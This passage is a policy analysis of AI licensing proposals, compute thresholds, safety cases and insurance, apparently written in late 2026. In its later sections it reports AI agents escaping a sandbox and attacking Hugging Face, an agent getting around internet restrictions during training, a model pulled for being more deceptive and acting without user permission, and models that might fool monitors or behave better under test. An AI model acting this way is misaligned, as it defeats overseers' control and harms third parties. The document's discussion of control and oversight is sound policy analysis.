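| Amodei's proposal | High-risk releases | Governments, after outside testing | Risks in four areas | Depends on the details |
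| S. 2938 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Energy Department runs the tests | Taking part | Unclear while a developer waits for its test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP or more | New Department of AI | Rules still to be written | The developer may not release |

The last column probably matters most for whether a rule turns into a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the 1938 drug law, a developer may proceed unless officials object, so an overworked or timid Commerce Department would let even dangerous models through. The Sanders and Casar bill works like the drug law after 1962, which made developers wait for approval. If the Department of Artificial Intelligence were overworked or timid, it would keep out all new advanced models, including safe ones.

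The power to stop a model can still discourage developers, even if it isn't a licensing requirement. A company that spends billions of dollars training a model has to consider that an official might suspend the model the day before release. A strict test for suspension, such as "imminent catastrophic risk", limits that danger, and so does a quick appeal to a court. The test in the Senate draft, as Reuters reported it, is looser, so the right to go to court matters more there.

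### What the November elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Several new members support strict AI rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards are in place, which would be another conditional ban.

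The elections also changed who decides when bills get a vote. In the Senate, Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that give them that power. In the House, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act by late November and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audit and disclosure requirements for companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human help.

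But no AI law changed on election day. The new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Donald Trump will still be president. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member votes, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. If the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule for most bills, they will need four Republican senators even to send him a bill.

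States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, and any of these states could copy California's law or pass a stricter one. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June and can use them again without waiting for Congress.

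## Whom does a compute threshold catch, and how does that change over time?

Most of the AI laws and bills described above apply to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2025, about a dozen developers had models above the lower threshold, and perhaps only two had clearly passed the higher one. If a threshold stays fixed, it will cover more developers each year, many of them far from the frontier. Developers will also find ways to train capable models with less computation, so some of those models will stay below the threshold.

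### How to estimate training computation

A developer can estimate the computation before training starts with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter afterward. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

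Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach that with a model of this size.

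*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training computation, so outsiders often don't know it. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training computation from the chips OpenAI used and how long they ran. For other models, it had to work backward from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Regulators would therefore need a company's own records to decide a close case.

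### Who is above each line

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might not be. The 33 came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Several others, such as OpenAI's o3, had no numerical estimate and could also have been above 10^26.

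That list ends around the middle of 2025, so both counts are now too low. Two forecasts from that spring give an idea of the growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected counts for both thresholds.

| Date | At or above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
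|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (count) | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 2030 (forecast) | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The ranges are wide because nobody knows how long spending on AI will keep growing. Epoch AI counts a model and the later versions built on it as one model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

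### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

An H100, a chip that many developers use for training, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run, it does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A developer could finish in three months with about 32,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

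Posted prices are now well above $2. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median rent for an H100 in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance. A company renting tens of thousands of chips would probably negotiate a lower price. The last column below assumes that the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP after five years |
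|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $14 million | $139 million | $26 million |
| $3.26 (reserved) | $23 million | $226 million | $42 million |
| $3.92 (on demand) | $27 million | $272 million | $51 million |

These costs cover a single successful run, without staff, data or failed experiments.

The assumed price decline looks reasonable over the longer term but not over the past year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average H100 rental price of $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, so the price fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year. But nearly all of that decline came before July 2025. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for some Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 2026, its second increase in three months, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

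Newer chips have not lowered the cost of computing much either. By Sarı's figures, the B200 rents for about twice as much as the H100, and its rated speed is a little over twice as high. If demand keeps rents high, a fixed compute threshold will take longer to reach small developers than the table suggests.

### How a fixed line drifts

More models cross a fixed threshold as developers spend more, as well as when computation gets cheaper. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the computation used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, mostly because companies buy more chips. At that rate, if a threshold is set at the size of the largest run, the largest run five years later would use about 2,000 times as much computation as the threshold.

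The threshold would then cover many ordinary models. In the same scenario, the world has 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only about 11 models released that year use more than a tenth as much computation as the largest training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, worry that regulators, who already lack technical staff, would spend their time on the ordinary models instead of the most dangerous ones.

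Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they can let a model below the threshold match one above it. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably above 10^25 FLOP and o3-mini below it.

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP today, and costs about $556 million at $2 per chip-hour, would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, which is below California's threshold. If the price of computation also fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, the model would then cost about $25 million.

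The two kinds of drift do not cancel out, because they affect different models. A legislature worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should lower the line as algorithms improve, even though that would cover more developers. A legislature worried about abilities that nobody has seen before should raise the line to keep pace with the largest models. Most lawmakers are worried about both, and no single threshold can address both, so it is hard to say which way the line should move. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff: a line below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily, and models at the frontier may already be dangerous.

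### What training computation leaves out

Some models, including o1, reason at length before they answer and do better on many tasks when given more time. This computation happens when someone uses the model, so it isn't included in a count of training FLOP. A model that is harmless with little computation during use could be dangerous with much more.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, raises the question of whether the original training counts toward the threshold. If it does, anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B and adjusts it slightly has a model above the EU's line. If it doesn't, someone could strip out the model's safeguards and stay far below the line. California's legislature tried to solve this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains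 that the final version would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the developer had started from a covered model and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million to fine-tune it. That would have spared hobbyists, but removing safeguards usually takes much less computation than the bill's minimum.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. By the formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's line. But Llama would use about two operations per parameter to write each token, or 8.1 × 10^24 in all. Counting those too would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, and the small model would be covered. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computation used to generate training data, but another legislature could decide differently.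 Even the EU's approach would miss a developer who collected the answers from somebody else's chatbot and didn't report it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list more questions of this kind. A training run often fails and restarts from a saved copy, so a law has to say whether the repeated work counts twice. If models start to learn continuously while people use them, counting all of that learning could push a modest model over the threshold just because it was popular. These questions have workable answers, but companies near the threshold will have an incentive to choose the accounting that keeps them under it, and regulators will have to audit their counts.

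### Ways to update or replace the line

A legislature could adjust the threshold by a fixed rule. It might set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that officials would only have to find out how large that run was. Or it could raise the threshold by a fixed factor each year, which would leave officials no discretion. But the threshold could then grow faster than the training runs. If the law multiplied it by 4.6 each year while the largest runs only doubled, a threshold that started at a tenth of the largest run would exceed it within three years and cover nobody.

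The final text of SB 1047 had a gentler version of this. It covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, any run that large would cost more than that, so the cost condition would have made no difference. But if the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, a developer could use almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP after five years without being covered. This would have protected smaller companies, but it would also have exempted any dangerous model that cost $100 million or less to train.

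Officials could also change the threshold themselves. Pistillo and colleagues think a threshold needs a way to be updated, and that crossing it should trigger only closer scrutiny. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold. If the Commission learns of a model that poses systemic risk and that the developer hasn't reported, it can also designate the model as such, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

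This flexibility would help with distilled models and unexpected breakthroughs, but it gives officials a lot of power over individual companies. Under the text of Article 52 published by the European Commission, a developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. That is a long wait when developers replace their models every few months. An official could also raise the threshold to spare a favored company, or lower it after a rival had paid for its training run.

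Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. They propose a test based on how much a company spends each year on AI research or computation, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. Accountants can check spending more easily than FLOP, and the rules would apply to everything a covered company does, including small models such as o3-mini and systems it never releases. The test also leaves officials little discretion once the law defines what counts as AI spending.

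California's revenue test for its heaviest duties is similar, but a start-up can raise billions from investors before it has much revenue, so spending seems a better measure. Neither test would catch a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which is a serious gap if the cost of training a model with a given ability falls as fast as in the example above.

A capability test would address the danger most directly. Officials would check whether a model could, for example, break into a secured network, and apply the law only to models that could. But nobody knows whether the law covers a model until someone tests it, and by then the developer may have already paid to train it. Whoever picks the tests and passing scores also decides who is covered, and so has more discretion than under any other remedy. Researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the worst risks, such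 as whether a model would deceive its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the law should help the public discover such dangers, which it can't do if it applies only after someone has found them.

A mixture of tests is probably the most practical arrangement. Training computation works well as a first filter because a developer can estimate it in advance and an auditor can verify it afterward. A capability test could then exempt harmless models above the threshold. To catch dangerous models below it, the law would also need to cover developers that spend heavily, whatever they train, or let officials designate individual models on published grounds.

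Whom a law covers also depends on how it combines its tests. If duties apply only to companies that meet both a computation test and a revenue test, as California's heaviest do, small developers are exempt, but so are some dangerous models. If meeting either test is enough, fewer dangerous models are exempt, but more companies have to comply.

### The line and the duties attached to it

A threshold determines only who has to obey a rule. The EU's AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act both use 10^25 FLOP, so they would cover many of the same models. But the EU's law lets a developer above the threshold keep working, while the American bill would make it stop and wait for a license, so only the American bill's requirements could amount to a ban.

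Even a very strict duty on models above the compute threshold would leave developers free to train smaller ones, so it would work as a cap on computation. Better algorithms would make that cap less restrictive each year by letting developers do more with the computation still allowed.

As more developers cross a fixed compute threshold over time, a strict license can become a ban for some of them, even if the duties stay the same. A testing requirement that OpenAI can easily afford might be impossible for a university or small company that crosses the threshold in 2030. Legislators could fix that by raising the threshold, or by keeping it where it is and lightening the duties for smaller developers.

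## Could any developer meet the conditions of an AI license?

Whether a developer could qualify for an AI license depends mostly on how the law defines "safe". Nobody can prove that a frontier model will never cause serious harm. A large company could probably satisfy a law that required a written plan, outside tests and constant monitoring. But if the law required a safety case that would convince a strict official, probably no developer could have made one for its most capable models in late 2026. Small developers and those that publish open-weight models would face further obstacles.

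### The unmeetable-standard argument

The argument that an AI license would really be a ban has two premises:

1. A developer gets a license only by showing that its model is safe.
2. No present method can show this for the most capable models.

If both premises are true and use "safe" in the same sense, the authority can never license those models. If "safe" means that a model can't cause harm, the second premise is true, but the first is probably false, because licensing authorities hardly ever demand that much. Even insulin would have failed that standard, and nuclear regulators license reactors that have a small chance of melting down.

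People who write about safety cases mostly use a weaker sense of "safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise ask only that a system be acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A model might be safe enough on a sealed network but not on the open internet, so an authority could license one use and refuse the other.

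In this weaker sense, the first premise describes a licensing rule that a legislature might actually pass. Whether the second premise is true then depends on current testing methods, and can change as they improve.

### ControlAI's licensing plan

One of the strictest proposals comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn Britain's AI Security Institute into a regulator that issues three licenses:

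- **Training license:** Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.
- **Compute license:** Cloud companies and data centers would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
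- **Application license:** Developers would need one to build a product on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product did not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities.

The compute license would cover much smaller operations than the training license. About a hundred H100 chips can in theory reach 10^17 FLOP per second, but even at that speed they would take more than three years to do 10^25 FLOP of training.

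A large developer could probably get the training license. Its plans would have to match commitments that leading companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and those companies already write similar documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks under California and EU law. But ControlAI does not say how convincing a plan would have to be, so a strict regulator could reject most plans.

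The plan's separate list of prohibitions is harder to satisfy, and it applies even to models below the compute threshold. It amounts to a conditional ban, because nobody could develop or deploy a system without a "robust safety case" about its dangerous capabilities. In a version of the plan for other countries, ControlAI explains this as robust arguments for why the AI won't use those capabilities. A developer would have to make at least part of that argument before training, when nobody can test the model yet.

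The plan also says AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, this would rule out some safety work. For example, OpenAI recommends using AI agents to help clean up training data so that models don't learn to cheat, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Automatic approval would spare many ordinary businesses a wait. For example, a company that built a customer service tool on a licensed chatbot could start at once. But if no frontier model qualified for a license, these businesses would have to use weaker models.

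In 2026 ControlAI turned to an open ban on superintelligence. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make developing such a system a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The bill would also require developers to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulation and some other skills. A developer can take a precaution such as filtering its training data even if it can't prove the result is safe. But the bill would treat a material improvement in one of these skills as a sign of substantial risk, so a more capable model could still expose its developer to prosecution.

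The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill, which is unlikely to pass because private members' bills rarely do (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government has also declined to support it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### How to show that a risk is low

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a developer could use into four types:

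- **Inability:** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** The model might be able to cause one, but the safeguards around it would prevent that.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could cause one but would not.
- **Deference:** Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. Developers then have to rely on the other arguments, which are harder to support with test results.

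Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model fails in a fraction q of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1−q)^n. If it does pass them all, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that q is below the value that would make this chance 5 percent, which is roughly:

q < 3/n

A developer would need 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. Even that might not be enough for a popular model, which could still fail a thousand times a day if people used it a billion times a day.

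Several layers of protection make the task easier. Suppose a harmful action has to get past the model's own training, a monitor and a sealed network. If each layer fails less than once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together less than once in a million attempts. Showing that each layer meets its 1-in-100 limit would take only about 300 tests of that layer without a failure.

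Both calculations depend on assumptions that a clever model could make false. If the model recognizes a test and behaves better during it, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. And a model that can fool its monitor may also be good at escaping from its network, in which case the layers would not fail independently.

### What developers could show in 2026

The inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm, was already weakening in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and added stronger safeguards as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical"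 level for hacking under the company's own rules.

OpenAI's experience also casts doubt on the tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. When employees began to use the model, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. Tests written this way will catch a known problem if it recurs, but a license applicant has to persuade officials that no serious problem will occur in the first place.

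The evidence on whether developers can control their AI systems is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, and attacked Hugging Face. The company then strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Staff were expected to pause the model's activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By mid-August, some work on Astra met the new standard, but much of the rest remained on hold. In September, another agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training and questioned a public chatbot.

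These failures don't show that control is impossible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company now thought developers should train frontier models without any live internet access, and that it had teams of its strongest models trying to break out. An inspector could check much more easily whether a computer cluster is cut off from the internet than whether a model has good intentions.

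But customers want models that can browse the web and run programs, so a developer cannot keep a model sealed off after release. OpenAI says alignment (training a model to act as people intend) becomes more important at that stage. It also says that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm." A license to train a model in isolation therefore looks easier to get today than a license to release it.

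Monitoring has a similar weakness. In a proposal reported in December, OpenAI's leaders said developers should show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They wanted the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that continues, the control argument will weaken just as developers come to depend on it. The proposal did not settle who would enforce the limits.

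In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Seven weeks later, it said it had introduced safety cases into its own process. If a regulator required the same rigor as for nuclear plants, OpenAI's documents would probably not pass.

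A less demanding standard can still allow some models and block others. In late September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to push ahead without the user's permission. GPT-6 Astra met the company's standard for release and GPT-6.1 Astra did not, which is how a working license is supposed to operate. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own models, and an outside authority might have refused both.

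Outside assessors are now starting to check such judgments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months to assess these claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behavior.
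- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A license applicant would have to argue much the same things. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. According to the blog, the assessors get less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Even so, the reports should be better evidence than the company's own statements.

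### How AI differs from drugs

Several proposals for AI licensing use the FDA as a model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's method, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. ControlAI's plan includes the power to refuse applicants but gives little detail about the tests. Without agreed tests, an applicant cannot know what counts as passing.

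Carpenter and Ezell describe conditions that make this method work for drugs, and find that frontier AI does not yet meet most of them.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule stays the same | Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| Known harms | Doctors know to look for liver damage, for example | Nobody has imagined some of the possible harms |
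| Enough data | Trials can measure how often most harms occur | Catastrophes have no track record |
| Visible testing | Regulators know about the trials | Developers may not document or share their tests |
| Visible development | Selling a new drug secretly is hard | Cloud companies could detect large training runs but might miss small ones |

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has been compared to the stress tests that regulators use on financial firms. Testers mostly check for dangers they have already thought of. Similarly, stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

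Carpenter and Ezell stress that they have not shown that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove harmful products but not block new ones, and officials gained more power as testing methods improved. If Congress had required modern proof of effectiveness in 1906, the requirement would probably have amounted to a ban on new drugs, because nobody yet knew how to run the trials.

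Carpenter and Ezell point out that a gradual approach has its own danger, because the worst AI accidents could be hard to recover from. Regulators might not be able to wait for a disaster before raising the standard.

Another part of drug regulation, the use of surrogate endpoints, may be useful sooner. The FDA often approves drugs based on these early signs, which stand in for the result people care about, such as a smaller tumor instead of a longer life. OpenAI's proposal to judge models partly by how well people can monitor them is similar. But medical researchers can eventually check whether patients with smaller tumors live longer, and nobody has comparable records to show how well monitoring predicts a catastrophe.

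### Security, insurance and expert staff

A license would probably also require developers to protect a model's weights, its trained parameters, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell note that an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf with little risk, but an unreleased model is still worth stealing. An authority might therefore want to inspect security before training begins.

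Large companies could probably keep out ordinary criminals, but no company can promise to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. If the law did not specify which attackers a developer had to withstand, an official could refuse anyone a license. A developer may need months to meet even an achievable standard. OpenAI said its stricter research security had required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays.

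An insurance requirement could be harder to meet than a security one. Suppose a model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average loss would be $100 million a year, which the largest developers could afford as a premium. But no insurer could pay the trillion, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to estimate the odds from. An abstract on LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* page describes catastrophic AI risks as uninsurable and says that insurers will need new methods to measure complex ones. A law requiring full coverage would therefore be a de facto ban. When nuclear reactor owners had the same problem, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required them to buy the insurance that was available and committed the government to cover further damage up to a limit.

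The authority would also need enough experts to judge the applications. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would need far fewer. The forecasts above imply about 38 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP between mid-2025 and the end of 2028. If each needed four teams the size of Apollo's for four months, the regulator would need about 300 specialists.

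But few people can do this work, and AI companies compete to hire them. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that Britain's AI Security Institute already has the expertise to become the regulator. That expertise would help, but deciding every application and defending refusals in court is a bigger job than advising on models.

Too few staff would mean long waits, which matter more for AI than for drugs or reactors. OpenAI had been ready to replace GPT-6 Astra within about a month. With a six-month review, a developer might get permission to release a model only after it had built a better one.

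Conditions that continue after approval also require staff. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26.

### Why open-weight developers have fewer arguments

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, correct it or shut it down. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above ControlAI's threshold, and Meta could not have promised to shut down every downloaded copy.

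So an open-weight developer can't use the control argument, and arguing that the model is trustworthy doesn't help much if users can train it to behave differently. The remaining argument is inability, which requires the developer to show that the model would remain harmless after other people modified it. Researchers are working on models that resist harmful retraining, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how far these methods will solve the problem.

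An open-weight developer could still get a license for a model too weak to be dangerous. It might also argue that a new model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one. But a strict authority would have to refuse a license for any model with dangerous abilities that were not already freely available. A license that is merely strict for companies that sell access to their models could therefore be a de facto ban for companies that publish them.

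### What a $10 million compliance cost does to a small developer

Suppose meeting the conditions costs $10 million, whatever the size of the project. That adds 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million project but triples the cost of a $5 million one. If each project's revenue is 30 percent more than its original cost, the large project still makes a profit of $20 million, while the small one loses $8.5 million.

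ControlAI's training license would not yet cover the small project. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the license's threshold. But if the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same budget would reach the threshold in about three years.

Some compliance costs are lower for smaller projects. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation it monitored, so a company that ran its models less would pay less, though it would still have to build the system. Small developers could also often use the inability argument, which costs the least to make. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, begins with low-cost evaluations for developers whose models are behind the frontier.

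Which developers would fail first therefore depends on the license. If it required a rigorous safety case but little paperwork, the leading developers would fail first, because they could no longer argue that their models were incapable of serious harm. If it required only a reasonable plan but also expensive audits for everyone, the leading developers would pass and small developers would drop out.

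### India's two-week permission rule

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, a requirement that lasted only briefly. Every chatbot then sometimes made things up, so officials could have called almost any model unreliable. The ministry did not say what an applicant had to show or when it would answer.

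Start-up founders protested, and within days a minister said the rule applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with an advisory that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked platforms to label unreliable output. The first version was replaced too soon to show how many developers would have received permission. But it shows how easily officials can write a requirement that nobody knows how to meet, apparently without intending a ban.

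### The objections of 2023

In a well-known objection to AI licensing, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that malicious developers would ignore the law. Governments could monitor data centers, but they would have to monitor more and more of them as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most while giving a handful of companies more power.

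Supporters of licensing can reply that the newest frontier models still need huge data centers, which are hard to hide. This is a good answer for frontier models but a weaker one for older capabilities, which get cheaper every year. Whether a delay of a few years would be worthwhile is a separate question.

The worry that licensing would concentrate power is reasonable if large companies can get licenses and small ones can't. But it conflicts with the argument that no company could meet the standard. A critic who makes both arguments against the same license has to explain how large companies would benefit from a license they couldn't get. One possible explanation is that a company that could keep selling its older models would no longer have to worry about a rival releasing a better one.

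Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, and argued that nobody can guarantee that people won't use such a tool for harm. Developers could meet a requirement to guarantee safety only by keeping the full model to themselves and selling limited access. Their employees, and anyone who stole the model, would then have a great advantage over everyone else.

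Howard is right that developers can't guarantee safety, but a license can require a low risk instead. He also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim has become harder to defend, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them. Howard could answer that testing an agent counts as using it, but then regulating use would cover much of what developers do before release.

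He prefers rules for risky applications, and would require disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. Developers could still train and publish models without permission. Such rules could work well for hospitals and power companies, which officials can inspect, but would do much less to stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home.

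## Would a de facto ban make AI safer?

A de facto ban on training more capable models would make AI safer if it lasted long enough for safety research to advance and if developers elsewhere stopped too. A ban in the United States alone would probably delay the most capable models by less than a year, because Chinese companies are not far behind. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were much shorter and mainly improved computer security. People who want a longer pause have good reasons to ask for it openly, even though a licensing law might be easier to pass.

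### What the extra time would be for

The case for a stop begins with the speed of AI progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

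When others proposed slowing down AI development in 2023, Amodei wondered what researchers would do with the time. Models then could barely deceive or manipulate anyone, so he compared studying their misbehavior to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

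In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Under his plan, which links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

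The first reason would disappear if every country stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful to ask anyone who opposes a stop, because the answer would show whether they only fear losing a race or would want to build the technology even without rivals.

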